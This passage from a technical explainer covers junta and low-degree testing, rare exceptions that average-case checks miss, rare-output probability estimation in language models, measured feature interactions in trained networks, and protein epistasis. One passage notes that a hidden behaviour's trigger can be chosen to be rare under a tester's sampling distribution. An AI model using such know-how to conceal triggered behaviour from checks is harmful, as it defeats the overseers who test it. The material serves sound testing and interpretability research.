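Bshouty and Haddad also test whether a yes/no function has degree at most d, using about 4^d + 1/ε runs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. A function that does depends on a limited number of inputs, so random blocks can separate them. The tester then builds a smaller function with one input per block, and checks that this function agrees with the original and has degree at most d. Like Blais's tester, this tester may reject functions that are only close to having degree at most d. A team can judge approximately whether f has low degree by applying the noise comparison above to f itself instead of the residual.

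A function can fail either kind of test and still have a short list. The parity of 100 inputs is far from every 99-junta and every function of degree 99, but its list has one entry. Bshouty and Haddad also cover "s-sparse polynomials", which are sums of products of 0/1 inputs, with 1 + 1 = 0. The AND of k inputs is a single product in that form but has 2^k nonzero Fourier coefficients, so their test doesn't measure the length of the list of interactions.

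### Testing on other distributions

Blais's tester works for any independent inputs, including rarely active features, provided it draws both x and the redrawn values from the right distribution. The choice of distribution can change the result. With fair coins, the OR of 100 features passes as a function of no inputs at all, but when each feature is on 1% of the time, matching it in 90% of contexts takes 76 inputs. A pass therefore shows only that the function is close to some k-junta on the tested distribution. It doesn't show which inputs matter, or how many, on any other distribution.

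When the distribution is unknown, a tester can combine logged inputs with runs of its own. The tester in *Almost Optimal Distribution-free Junta Testing* (Bshouty, 2019) takes each logged input and switches off everything outside the blocks found so far. If the output changes, a binary search finds another block. For k = 10 and ε = 0.01, this stage ends after about 1,000 logged inputs in a row without a change, and it uses at most about 10,000 in total. Later steps check that each block contains only one relevant input and that these inputs determine the output. Overall, the tester needs O((k/ε) log(k/ε)) logged inputs and runs, so not knowing the distribution adds only a logarithmic factor.

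This is consistent with the limit on queries that Lange and Qiao proved, which applies to learners that must do nearly as well as the best k-junta. Bshouty's tester only has to accept exact k-juntas. It may reject a function that depends on only ten inputs across the logged examples but on others elsewhere. Tal and Yuan note that the small number of queries depends heavily on this exactness.

With only a log and no queries, testing whether a few inputs determine the output takes as many examples as finding those inputs, up to a constant factor. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025) proved this in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent* by showing that, for both tasks, the brute-force search from the previous section uses the fewest examples possible, up to a constant factor. With the constant set to 1, testing whether some ten of a thousand inputs determine the output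 to within ε = 0.01 takes about 29,000 examples, and the search has to check 2.6 × 10²³ sets. If the list already names its ten inputs, there is only one set to check, and about 5,800 examples are enough.

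## Rare inputs: what an average guarantee leaves out

A list that passes the checks in the previous section can still be wrong on a small share of settings, and the checks don't control which ones. Suppose the network and the list both give yes/no answers, coded as ±1, and disagree on a fraction δ of settings. The squared difference is 4 where they disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the average squared error is 4δ. If the decision is balanced and δ is one in a million, R² is 0.999996. Random sampling takes 1/δ runs on average to find a disagreement, and about 3/δ for a 95% chance of finding one.

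### An AND of twenty inputs

Suppose a score's ordinary terms have a total variance of 1, and the score gains one extra point when twenty particular inputs are all on. If independent fair coin flips set the inputs, this happens in one of 1,048,576 settings. This AND term has a variance of about one in a million, so a list that omits it has an R² of 0.999999. A check on 10,000 random masks has about a 1% chance of including any with all twenty inputs on.

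Even if the exception adds 100 points, or 100 times the standard deviation of everything else, the list's R² is still about 0.99. The search algorithms are also unlikely to find the exception, because its Fourier expansion has about a million coefficients of equal size.

With masked text, the rare setting may be the one people care about most. Every input is on in the original, unmasked text, so the list gets that text wrong despite its excellent R² on random masks. Checking this takes one run. If the list fails there, masking one word at a time shows which words are responsible, because the error disappears whenever one of the twenty is masked. But if the rare setting requires ten of the twenty inputs to be off, this check won't reveal the problem.

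### Being right at every setting

The AND of n inputs is 1 when all the inputs are on and 0 otherwise. The constant 0 approximates it with an average squared error of 1/2ⁿ, but is off by 1 when all the inputs are on. Nisan and Szegedy (1994) proved in *On the Degree of Boolean Functions as Real Polynomials* that a polynomial within 1/3 of the AND at every setting of the inputs must have degree at least √(n/6).

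Their proof averages the polynomial over all ways of reordering the inputs. The result depends only on m, the number of inputs that are on, and is a polynomial q(m) whose degree is at most the original degree d. It has to climb from at most 1/3 at m = n − 1 to at least 2/3 at m = n, so its steepest slope c is at least 1/3. At whole numbers q stays between −1/3 and 4/3, and between them it can leave this range by at most c/2 on each side. Markov's inequality for polynomials then gives

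c ≤ d²(c + 5/3)/n,

and since c is at least 1/3, d² must be at least n/6.

A degree of about √(2n) is enough. The Chebyshev polynomial T_k stays between −1 and 1 on the interval from −1 to 1 and grows quickly outside it. Dividing T_k(m/(n − 1)) by its value at m = n gives a function that is exactly 1 when all inputs are on and small everywhere else. For a thousand inputs, the lowest degree that works is therefore between 13 and 45. *The Polynomial Method Strikes Back* (2017) gives the same √n growth for any fixed error below that of the best constant guess.

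Reducing the worst-case error can greatly increase the average error. For the AND of twenty inputs, the degree-6 Chebyshev construction is within 0.29 of the correct value at every setting, but its average squared error is about 0.05, roughly 50,000 times that of the constant 0.

For some functions, the degrees required by the two standards differ much more. *The Approximate Degree of DNF and CNF Formulas* (2022) constructs ORs of ANDs, with size polynomial in n, that need a degree close to n (at least about n^(1−δ), for any chosen δ above 0) to be approximated at every setting. The degree these functions need for a fixed average error grows only in proportion to log n, by the circuit theorems described earlier.

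Shor's factoring algorithm is a well-known example from quantum computing. The Aaronson–Ambainis theorem makes it possible to predict the behavior of quantum algorithms, but it guarantees those predictions only on most inputs. As Blanc and colleagues explain, Shor's algorithm works by finding the period of a periodic string, and only a tiny fraction of strings are periodic. Its enormous speed-up is consistent with the theorem because it occurs on inputs the guarantee does not cover.

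### Exact low degree rules out rare exceptions

If the network's function and the list both have degree at most d, they can't disagree only on rare settings. Their difference p also has degree at most d, and any such polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is nonzero on at least 1/2^d of all settings. This follows from the argument that gave the earlier lower limit on influence. If M is one of the largest sets in p, then for each way of fixing the inputs outside M, at least one of the at most 2^d settings of the inputs in M makes p nonzero.

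For d = 5, any disagreement occurs on at least 1 in 32 input settings. However many inputs there are, 95 random runs have a 95% chance of finding a disagreement, and with 436 runs the chance of missing it is below one in a million. For d = 20, a 95% chance requires about 3 million runs. The AND of twenty inputs shows that the bound can't be improved.

If each feature is on with a small probability p, the guaranteed fraction falls to p^d, or one in ten billion for p = 0.01 and d = 5. A team that can set the features itself can instead test by turning each feature on or off with a fair coin flip. The result also applies to rare features, because two functions of degree 5 that agree on all fair-coin settings are identical.

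A function can have nearly all its weight at low orders and still have rare exceptions. Adding the AND of twenty inputs to a function of degree 5 puts less than a millionth of a unit of weight above order 5, but the sum has the kind of exception that the lemma excludes. Testing can't establish exact degree either. Bshouty and Haddad cite a lower bound showing that any such test needs at least on the order of 1/ε runs, so a test with a million runs will miss exceptions much rarer than one in a million.

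The limit on degree therefore has to come from the network's design. A network of three stacked bilinear layers has degree at most 8, so if it differs from a list of degree 8 on any input, it differs on at least one input in 256. Most networks have no such limit. For real-valued scores, the differences may also be too small to distinguish from rounding errors.

### Testing the cases of concern more often

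If the degree has no limit, one can sample inputs so that the cases of concern come up more often. If each input is on with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5, all twenty are on in 12% of settings. R² measured on these settings will clearly show a missing AND. For text, this means starting from a passage that matters and masking only a few words.

The same runs can also estimate how often the exception occurs under fair coins, using a method called importance sampling. All twenty inputs are (0.5/0.9)²⁰, or 0.0000078, times as likely to be on under fair coins as in these runs. Multiplying 12% by this factor gives the original one in a million. Three hundred runs are enough to estimate it to within about 15%.

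Changing the input distribution helps only if the new one favours the settings that trigger the exception. If the exception needs ten inputs on and ten off, turning each input on with probability 0.9 makes it rarer, at about one sample in 29 billion. Someone hiding a behaviour can choose a trigger that is unlikely under the tester's distribution.

### Measuring error relative to the "yes" cases

Another remedy changes how a test counts errors. The usual junta tests divide the number of wrong settings by the total number of settings, so a decision that is "yes" on less than a fraction ε of all settings passes as a constant "no". Chen, Pires and colleagues (2025) instead divide by the number of settings where the tested function is "yes", in *Testing Juntas and Junta Subclasses with Relative Error*. By this measure, a constant "no" has an error of 100% on the AND of twenty inputs.

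*Relative-error monotonicity testing* (2024), which introduced the measure, gives a simple test for k-juntas that takes about k · 2^k/ε runs. The test works because a k-junta that outputs "yes" on any setting must do so on at least 1/2^k of settings. For k = 20 and ε = 0.1, it takes about 210 million runs. Chen and colleagues reduce this to about (k/ε) log(k/ε), or roughly 1,100 runs with the constant set to 1.

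The test also needs random examples of "yes" settings. Without them, finding even one "yes" can take a huge number of runs, as *Halfspaces are hard to test with relative error* (2025) points out.

Examples of "yes" aren't enough, because a list that always predicts "yes" would match all of them. For narrower classes, such as small decision trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check for both false "no" and false "yes" predictions. They discard every candidate that predicts "no" on a known "yes" example, and from the rest take the one that predicts "yes" on the fewest settings. They then draw random settings where this candidate predicts "yes" and check that the function also outputs "yes". A team can do the same with a list of interactions, using recorded incidents as the "yes" examples and then running the network on cases where the list predicts an incident.

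The difficulty of relative-error testing depends on the kind of function. Testing for a single AND takes about 1/ε runs and examples, as in ordinary testing. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) gives an efficient test for ORs of ANDs. For linear thresholds, the number of runs in an ordinary test doesn't depend on n, but a relative-error test needs at least about log n runs, according to Chen and colleagues.

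### Estimating very small probabilities

If nobody has seen the behaviour, there are no "yes" examples to use, but one can still try to estimate how likely it is. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to do this on transformers with one, two and four layers. They drew random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of Spanish word fragments, and estimated how often a model would rank a particular token (a word or fragment) first. They had used billions of runs to find the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, but they allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

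The importance sampling methods search for inputs that produce the token. Another method extrapolates from the network's internal activity. It splits the activity just before the output into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling did better overall, but it depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Finding an input that produces a given code is practically impossible, but estimating the code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

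*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found weaknesses in both approaches. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a real user wouldn't know. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often gave exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

Parulekar and Liu's own method, splitting, writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If a tenth of the samples reach the first level, a tenth of those reach the second, and so on, then one in a million reach the sixth. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted far more, the recombination method could do better because it tends to overestimate, an error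 a safety team may prefer.

Splitting needs a score that rises as the event gets closer. If the output is only "yes" or "no", an AND of twenty inputs gives the same answer with nineteen inputs on as with none, so there are no intermediate levels. The network's raw score may rise gradually as more inputs turn on, which is another reason to work with scores instead of the yes-or-no output.

Splitting can also work without access to a model's internals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it to estimate how often prompts cause excessively long answers. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 runs. They built the prompts from a second model's vocabulary, and the estimates varied substantially with the choice of that model, so they don't measure how often real users get such answers.

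A rare answer can also come from the model's own randomness. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. When the model always chose the most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A list of interactions for the most likely answer would miss nearly all of these cases. They used importance sampling with a version of the model altered to be less safe, which cut the number of samples needed by a factor of 10 to 20. Harmless rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

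Rare probabilities can sometimes be estimated without sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, calculate how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer, using its averages, correlations and some higher-order statistics. Their method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with an error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. But it has good guarantees only for networks with random weights, and extending it to trained networks is an open problem.

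### Certificates for single inputs

Sometimes the question is about one particular setting of the inputs. A certificate for that setting is a set of inputs whose values force the output, whatever values the other inputs take and however rare that combination is. For the AND of twenty inputs, any one input that is off certifies a "no", but certifying a "yes" takes all twenty.

For scores, the fractional certificates from the proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem give a weaker guarantee that holds around every setting. If a function has degree at most 5 and outputs from −1 to 1, the weights in its certificate add up to at most 247. With a million inputs, flipping 400 of them at random therefore changes the output by at most 0.1 on average, even from an extremely rare starting point.

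Checking a certificate by sampling can also miss rare inputs. Suppose someone proposes that the values of eleven inputs force a "no". We can fix those eleven and redraw the others at random, but we will probably miss the exceptions if they make up only one in a million of the remaining settings. Fixing inputs can't raise a function's degree, so if the function has degree at most 5, any exceptions make up at least one in 32 of the remaining settings, and 95 runs will probably find one.

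## What has been measured in trained networks

The largest set of measurements comes from Kang and colleagues, who listed interactions within 360 texts. For 160 film reviews, they masked words and recorded how positively DistilBERT, a small language model, scored the result. They masked whole sentences for 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and words for 100 DROP questions, which involve counting or arithmetic on a passage. For both sets of questions, they measured how likely Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was to produce its original answer. Each text took between 16,000 and 43,000 runs, not counting those used to measure R².

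| Text and inputs | Number of inputs | Terms in the list | R², single inputs | R², with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 8–15 | 370 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, words | 64–127 | 118 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Reviews, words | 1,024–2,047 | 82 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 8–15 | 108 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, sentences | 64–127 | 73 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| DROP, words | 32–63 | 77 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
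| DROP, words | 512–1,023 | 36 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

On the longest reviews, 82 terms gave a higher R² than a regression with one coefficient for each of more than a thousand words. So a list can be both shorter and more accurate if it includes interactions. The perfect score on the shortest reviews is less impressive because the list there contained an average of 37% of all possible sets.

The variance left unexplained is 29% for the longest reviews and 45% for the longest DROP passages. Kang and colleagues used the same number of bins for every text, so the search may have missed interactions that more runs would have found. The remaining weight could also be spread over a huge number of tiny terms, too many for any short list.

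For short texts, Kang and colleagues also fitted every set up to a given order. The R² of the best such list is the share of weight up to that order, so these fits give a rough breakdown:

| Texts with 8–15 inputs | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Not explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 84% | 12% | 3% | 1% | about 0 |
| HotpotQA | 38% | 25% | 14% | 7% | 16% |

Answering the HotpotQA questions requires combining several sentences, and their Fourier weight falls off much more slowly with degree. A tool that ignored interactions beyond pairs would do well on the reviews but miss more than a third of the variance on the questions.

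Random masking also biases the results toward low-order interactions, because a response that needs ten particular words at once appears in only one mask out of 1,024 on average. These percentages therefore describe the models' outputs on half-masked text, and their outputs on the intact text could depend on larger sets of words.

### Checks that start from the intact text

Some of the evidence doesn't depend on half-masked text. Kang and colleagues used each list to predict which few inputs would change the output most if removed from the full text, and then removed them. On long texts, the inputs chosen using interactions changed the output more than those chosen using single effects. Butler and colleagues found the same on four datasets, with improvements of over 20%.

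HotpotQA also has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. In one example with 128 sentences, the largest interaction of order 3 consisted of exactly the three labelled sentences. Across the whole set, SPEX's top ten interactions matched the labels better than those from two methods that fit every triple, and SPEX needed fewer runs.

Lists of interactions for the same text can differ between models. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered the altered trolley problem correctly 11.8% of the time, about as rarely as GPT-4o mini, but different words were responsible. Llama's list included an interaction among "you", "haven't" and "yet", from a closing sentence about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised its accuracy to 20.8%.

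### Large interactions and their subsets

ProxySPEX needs about a tenth of the runs that SPEX does because it assumes that if a set of inputs has a large interaction, so do its subsets. To test this assumption, Butler and colleagues ran SPEX on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, continuing on each until R² exceeded 0.9. They then listed the k largest interactions and removed one input at a time from each. On average, more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also on the list. Nearly every interaction on the list could also be built up from the empty set one input at a time without leaving the list.

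These rates overstate the strength of the hierarchy. A single input has only the empty set below it, so it scores 100% whenever the constant term is on the list. In Butler and colleagues' example, the list is the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1,3}. The only pair, {1,3}, scores 50% because {3} is not on the list, but the overall rate is still 7/8.

Hierarchy can also come from the choice of expansion. An AND of four words has equal Fourier coefficients on all 16 subsets, so it scores 100% even though it is a single rule. The measurements are still evidence against large isolated interactions, such as parities, in these examples, because SPEX can find those without relying on smaller sets and it found few.

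In further tests on texts and captioned images with 60 to 512 inputs, the R² of ProxySPEX kept rising with more masks after the R² of single-input lists had levelled off. For the two question-answering tasks, the paper's main text and appendix name different Llama models. ProxySPEX reduced total time by less than it reduced the number of runs, because fitting the trees also takes time. Total time fell about threefold for DistilBERT and fivefold for the image model CLIP.

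### Training images, attention heads and tables

Butler and colleagues also treated the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as switches. They reused the results of 300,000 networks that other researchers had trained, each on a random half of the images. They looked for sets of training images that jointly affected how each of 60 test images was classified. They found near-duplicates, whose combined effect was smaller than the sum of their separate effects, and images from different classes that seemed to help only in combination. They call their rule for separating the two kinds a heuristic. There were also few runs for so many inputs, so these are examples of strong interactions and not a complete list.

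The experiment on attention heads covered three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at a time, which gave 96 switches, one per head. It measured accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random sets of heads, and used the resulting list of interactions to decide which heads to keep. On the other 111 questions, models pruned this way were more accurate than models pruned using single effects, and more accurate than the best of 5,000 random choices. Accuracy measured on 111 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so small differences could be due to chance.

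Interactions, especially those within a layer, made up a larger share of the weight in deeper layers. Some of the interaction weight may come from the method, because after switching heads off, Butler and colleagues scaled up the output of the remaining heads in the same layer to compensate. This makes each head's effect depend on how many others remain, which creates an interaction even if the heads are otherwise independent. But the scaling was the same at every depth, so it doesn't obviously explain the increase in deeper layers.

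A follow-up, *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026), applied SPEX to TabPFN-2, a network that predicts one column of a table from the others. It listed the interactions for each row, kept those that appeared most often, and added them to a simpler model that people can read. Across 79 datasets, this method usually gave better predictions than two standard ways of choosing interactions. On regression tasks, its average rank among nine methods was 3.5, compared with 4.6 and 5.2 for the standard ones.

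Some interactions therefore recur across inputs and are useful outside the network where SPEX found them. But the tables had fewer than ten columns, so each row had at most 512 masks and the search could try nearly all of them. A table's columns also keep the same meaning from row to row, unlike the word switches in different reviews.

### Sparse ANDs and ORs

Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University separately studies Harsanyi interactions, the AND terms of the Möbius expansion. The group claims that a network's output on a given input comes from a small number of these terms, typically 50 to 150, and that they are the patterns the network uses. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses OR terms as well as AND terms. An OR term applies when at least one word in a set is present.

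The group emphasises that these terms reproduce the output on every possible mask, which a Möbius expansion does for any function, including random noise. The evidence therefore has to come from how few terms are needed. Ten words give only 1,024 outputs to reproduce, so a list of 150 terms is about a sevenfold compression. The method can also split each output between the AND and OR parts in whatever way makes the list shortest, which gives it more freedom than a single expansion.

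Qihan Ren and others in the group published a proof of sparsity in 2024. (This is a different Ren from the one who studied replacement values.) Let u(k) be the average output when exactly k inputs are kept, minus the output when all are masked. As Zhang and colleagues restate it, the proof assumes that:

1. No AND term has order above some limit M.
2. u(k) never falls as k increases.
3. For some constant p, u(j) is at least (j/k)^p · u(k) whenever j is at most k.

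For example, if p = 2, halving the number of inputs kept must preserve at least a quarter of the average effect. The parity of all the inputs breaks the second condition because u(k) alternates between 0 and 1. The AND of all the inputs breaks the third because its output is 0 until the last input is present.

The first condition assumes the low order we want to establish. With ten inputs we can check it by trying every mask, but with a thousand we can't. The other two conditions concern averages, so they limit the sum of the terms at each order, not the number of terms. Suppose a score adds up a thousand inputs and all 499,500 of their pairs, with half the pairs counting +1 and half −1. The pairs cancel in every average, and all three conditions hold with M = 2 and p = 1. To guarantee a much shorter list, we therefore also need a limit on how much the terms cancel.

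Cancellation is common. Zhang and colleagues tracked AND and OR terms while fine-tuning five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on emotion labels, legal questions or general instructions. They used selected words from each prompt as inputs and the first word or fragment of the answer as the output. In roughly the first 1,000 training steps, the models lost many high-order terms whose effects almost cancelled. Most of the remaining terms were low-order. Later, new high-order terms appeared and again mostly cancelled, while the gap between training and test loss grew.

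Zhang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise and then overfits, and they suggest using interactions to decide when to stop. They trained for 30 passes through the data, so some overfitting is expected. In most cases, more than half of the surviving terms, weighted by strength, also appeared with the same sign in a second fine-tuned model. Predictions from the surviving terms alone had a lower test loss than predictions from the removed terms.

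Kang and colleagues' criticism that Möbius terms amplify noise is relevant to the high-order terms. The group's method tries to deal with noise by adjusting each output by up to 1% of the difference between the full and fully masked prompts. For ten words, though, these adjustments can change the AND term on all ten by about five times that difference. Very small changes in how a model responds to masked prompts could therefore make high-order terms appear or disappear. The low-order terms that two models share are much better supported.

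### Neurons and learned features

Apart from attention heads, the inputs discussed so far lie outside the network. Reing and colleagues applied their method, Activation Spectroscopy, to neurons inside it. They varied dropout, which switches neurons off at random during training, in a small network that recognised handwritten digits. With more dropout, the important sets of neurons became smaller and more neurons duplicated each other, as we would expect if the network had learned not to rely on particular combinations.

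They then studied one layer of RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned to label emotions, and found important sets of up to four neurons. On a sample of 6,400 sentences, changing at least one of these sets changed the label 32.4% of the time. In one sentence, changing neuron 700 alone changed the label, but changing neurons 436 and 744 as well cancelled the effect. Such differences between changing one neuron and changing its group occurred in only 0.96% of cases, so although the neurons clearly affect the label, there is little evidence that they do so jointly. The label changes only when a score crosses a cutoff, so a test on the raw scores might find more joint effects.

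Koromilas and colleagues come closest to the original aim of listing how features combine. Their PolySAE learns 16,384 features for one layer of a language model, with 64 active at a time. They trained it on four models with up to 2 billion parameters. Adding the terms for pairs and triples hardly changed how accurately the features reproduced the layer's activity. On GPT-2 Small, the error rose from 0.52 to 0.55 with one standard kind of autoencoder and fell from 0.60 to 0.58 with another. But single features predicted properties such as a text's language or topic about 8% better on average.

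Koromilas and colleagues found more than a negligible interaction in 292,361 (0.6%) of the about 50 million pairs among the 10,000 most active features of GPT-2 Small. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate 70,000 of these pairs, and 8,550 (12%) scored above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two features would suggest together. A pair's interaction strength had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its features were active together, so the pair terms aren't simply a count of common combinations.

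The strengths of these 292,361 pairs aren't independent, because PolySAE saves parameters by building all its pair terms from a small number of shared directions, typically 64. The pair terms describe how features combine to represent the activity in one layer, not how that activity leads to the network's output.

Koromilas and colleagues tested effects on the output by adding the directions of two features to GPT-2's activity. When they added the features for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Over 324 such tests, the intended word moved up the model's ranking 71% of the time and down in only three cases. But the tests left out the pair term, so the result is stronger evidence for the features than for the interactions.

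### From one prompt to a million features

Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models. With the same settings as before, running SPEX on a million features would take 77,568 runs, about twice as many as for 973 inputs, because the number of tests per bin grows with log n. But those settings can separate only a few hundred interactions. If each feature had even a small effect of its own, the list would have a million entries and the search would need more than 100 million runs.

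The masks would be a worse problem, because a fair-coin mask on a million features turns on about 500,000 of them, while PolySAE allows 64 at a time. Even a perfect R² on such masks would be no evidence of how the network normally behaves.

The practical alternative is to switch only the features that are active on one prompt. These methods can easily handle 64 switches. The resulting list would cover only that prompt, like the lists for reviews, and would leave out every inactive feature, including any that would have changed the answer if switched on. Combining such lists into one for the whole model should be easier with features than with words, since a feature stays the same from prompt to prompt, as a table's column does from row to row. But a combination that is active in one context in a billion would still be missing from the lists for a million prompts.

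### A protein model with denser interactions

Some trained networks have no short list of interactions, even for a small problem. Tsui and Aghazadeh (2024), in *On Recovering Higher-order Interactions from Protein Language Models*, studied ESM2, a model trained on protein sequences much as language models are trained on text. They ran 228 experiments on three proteins, changing the amino acids at chosen sites. Every input was a complete sequence with no blank markers, though most would never occur in nature.

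Each site can hold any of 20 amino acids, so the expansion needs 19 coefficients for each site and 19^k for each set of k sites. Ten sites need 190 coefficients for single sites, 16,245 for pairs and 823,080 for triples. The total for all orders is 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion.

Tsui and Aghazadeh sorted the experiments by how sparse the interactions were and how rugged the function was, meaning how sharply the output changed between similar sequences. Most experiments fell into three regions, two of which suited sparse Fourier methods. They tested recovery on ten sites of one protein from each of those two regions. With 7 million runs, a tiny share of the 10 trillion possible sequences, R² was 0.72 for the protein from the sparser region and 0.66 for the other. This took more than 150 times as many runs as SPEX used to reach a similar R² on reviews of over a thousand words.

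ESM2's training data doesn't include measurements of how well proteins work, so interactions in the model need not match those in real proteins. *ORBIT-FMIB* (2026) examines whether the model's internal activity contains information about third- and fourth-order interactions between mutations. If it does, biologists could use the model to predict such interactions without an experiment for each new protein.

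## Interactions between mutations: what genetics has found

Biologists can measure interactions in real proteins by building the variants and testing them. They call these interactions epistasis, meaning that the effect of one mutation depends on which others are present. If each of n mutations is either present or absent, a trait such as a protein's brightness is a function of n bits, and it has the same Fourier expansion as a masked network. (Geneticists usually call it the Walsh expansion, and they call the function a fitness landscape.)

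If n is small enough, a laboratory can measure all 2ⁿ combinations of n mutations. Researchers can then compute every coefficient directly from this complete landscape, without a search or any assumption about which orders of interaction matter. The only uncertainty comes from measurement error.

### Small landscapes

Weinreich, Lan and colleagues (2013), in *Should evolutionary geneticists worry about higher-order epistasis?*, collected 14 landscapes that were complete for three to seven mutations. In one of them, Malcolm and colleagues had measured the melting temperature of a bird enzyme, lysozyme, with every combination of three mutations. The eight temperatures lie between 70.6 and 77.5 degrees, and their Fourier coefficients give these figures:

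| Order | Share of variance | Mean squared effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.4% | 5.71 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.36 |

The last column multiplies each coefficient by 2^k before squaring, where k is its order. A pair's effect is then the four-part difference from the section on choosing the inputs, averaged over the other mutations. On this scale the triple is slightly larger than a typical pair, although it accounts for only about a tenth as much variance as the pairs do.

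Using this scale, Weinreich and colleagues found that higher-order effects were on average at least as large as pair effects in almost every landscape. But the scale inflates higher-order effects. Even if the trait values were random numbers, the mean squared effect would rise fourfold with each order. The scale also magnifies errors. An error of 0.2 degrees in each temperature would give lysozyme's triple effect a standard error of 0.57, almost as large as the effect itself, which is 0.6.

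Higher-order effects can still matter for evolution, which usually adds one mutation at a time. Five mutations in a bacterial enzyme together raise resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. They can appear in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. If the mutations didn't interact, it would rise at every step in all 120. Weinreich and colleagues grouped the interactions by how many mutations each involves and put them back one group at a time. The number of orders in which resistance always rises fell almost in a straight line.

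Sailer and Harms (2017), in *High-order epistasis shapes evolutionary trajectories*, removed the high-order terms from measured landscapes of five mutations. This changed which evolutionary paths were open and how likely each one was. A term's effect on the paths depended on its size, not its order. Each step depends on the difference between two neighbouring variants, so a small prediction error can reverse the step's predicted direction even when R² over the whole landscape is high.

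### Thirteen mutations in a fluorescent protein

Poelwijk, Socolich and Ranganathan (2019), in *Learning the pattern of epistasis linking genotype and phenotype in a protein*, started from a blue and a red fluorescent protein that differ by 13 mutations. They built all 8,192 combinations, put them into bacteria, sorted the cells by brightness and used DNA barcodes to identify the bright ones. They also corrected for curvature in the measurement. This is how well different lists reproduced the brightness of all the variants:

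| Terms in the list | Number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| All statistically significant terms | 260 | 0.98 |
| Largest terms | 81 | 0.96 |
| Largest terms | 48 | 0.94 |
| All terms up to order 2 | 92 | 0.87 |
| Significant terms measured from the blue protein | 31 | −0.04 |

The 260 significant terms go up to order 7, and most involve three or more mutations. If all 8,192 terms were noise, about 80 would pass the 1% significance threshold, and about 24 of those would have order 8 or above. None of the 260 does, so most are probably real.

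The landscape is therefore sparse but not low-order. Its 48 largest terms of any order explain more of the variance than all 92 terms up to pairs. A search that stopped at pairs would have produced a longer list and still missed 13% of the variance.

When Poelwijk and colleagues measured every effect from one reference protein, they needed all terms up to order 11 for a reasonable R² (last row of the table). One triple of mutations shows how much a single background can mislead. In one variant, Y197R lowers brightness by 0.57, but it raises brightness by 0.49 once F143S is present. Adding a third mutation, V45A, removes this interaction almost completely. The three-way interaction is therefore −1.07 in that variant, but only −0.29 when averaged over all backgrounds.

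### How many variants to measure

Measuring a complete landscape soon becomes impossible as the number of mutations grows, since 40 mutations have about a trillion combinations. Poelwijk and colleagues tried compressed sensing on random samples of the variants. They found that 6% to 11% of the variants, or roughly 490 to 900, were enough to estimate the largest terms and predict the rest of the landscape.

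In *On the sparsity of fitness functions and implications for learning*, Brookes, Aghazadeh and Listgarten (2022) asked how to predict that number before an experiment. They started from the rule used for random masks, in which the number of measurements grows as the number of nonzero terms times the logarithm of the number of candidates. With 81 nonzero terms among 8,192 candidates and the unknown constant set to 1, the rule gives 730 measurements, in the middle of the range that worked for the fluorescent protein.

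Nobody knows the number of nonzero terms in advance, so Brookes and colleagues estimate it from the protein's three-dimensional structure. They define each position's neighbourhood as itself and the positions it touches, and treat the trait as a sum of random functions, one per neighbourhood. Each function is a junta on its neighbourhood, so only subsets of a neighbourhood can have nonzero coefficients. With 100 positions and neighbourhoods of five, at most 3,200 of the 10³⁰ coefficients can be nonzero. The approach gave accurate estimates of the number of measurements needed for two protein landscapes and one RNA landscape. It also identified many of the important higher-order terms, using only a list of which pairs of positions touch.

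### Curves and noise that look like interactions

Suppose a protein has brightness 100, one mutation doubles that brightness, and another triples it. The mutations act independently, but whether they interact in the expansion depends on the scale and on the instrument, which in the last two columns can't measure brightness above 400.

| Mutations | Brightness | Log₁₀ | Reading | Log₁₀ of reading |
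|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 2.00 | 100 | 2.00 |
| First | 200 | 2.30 | 200 | 2.30 |
| Second | 300 | 2.48 | 300 | 2.48 |
| Both | 600 | 2.78 | 400 | 2.60 |
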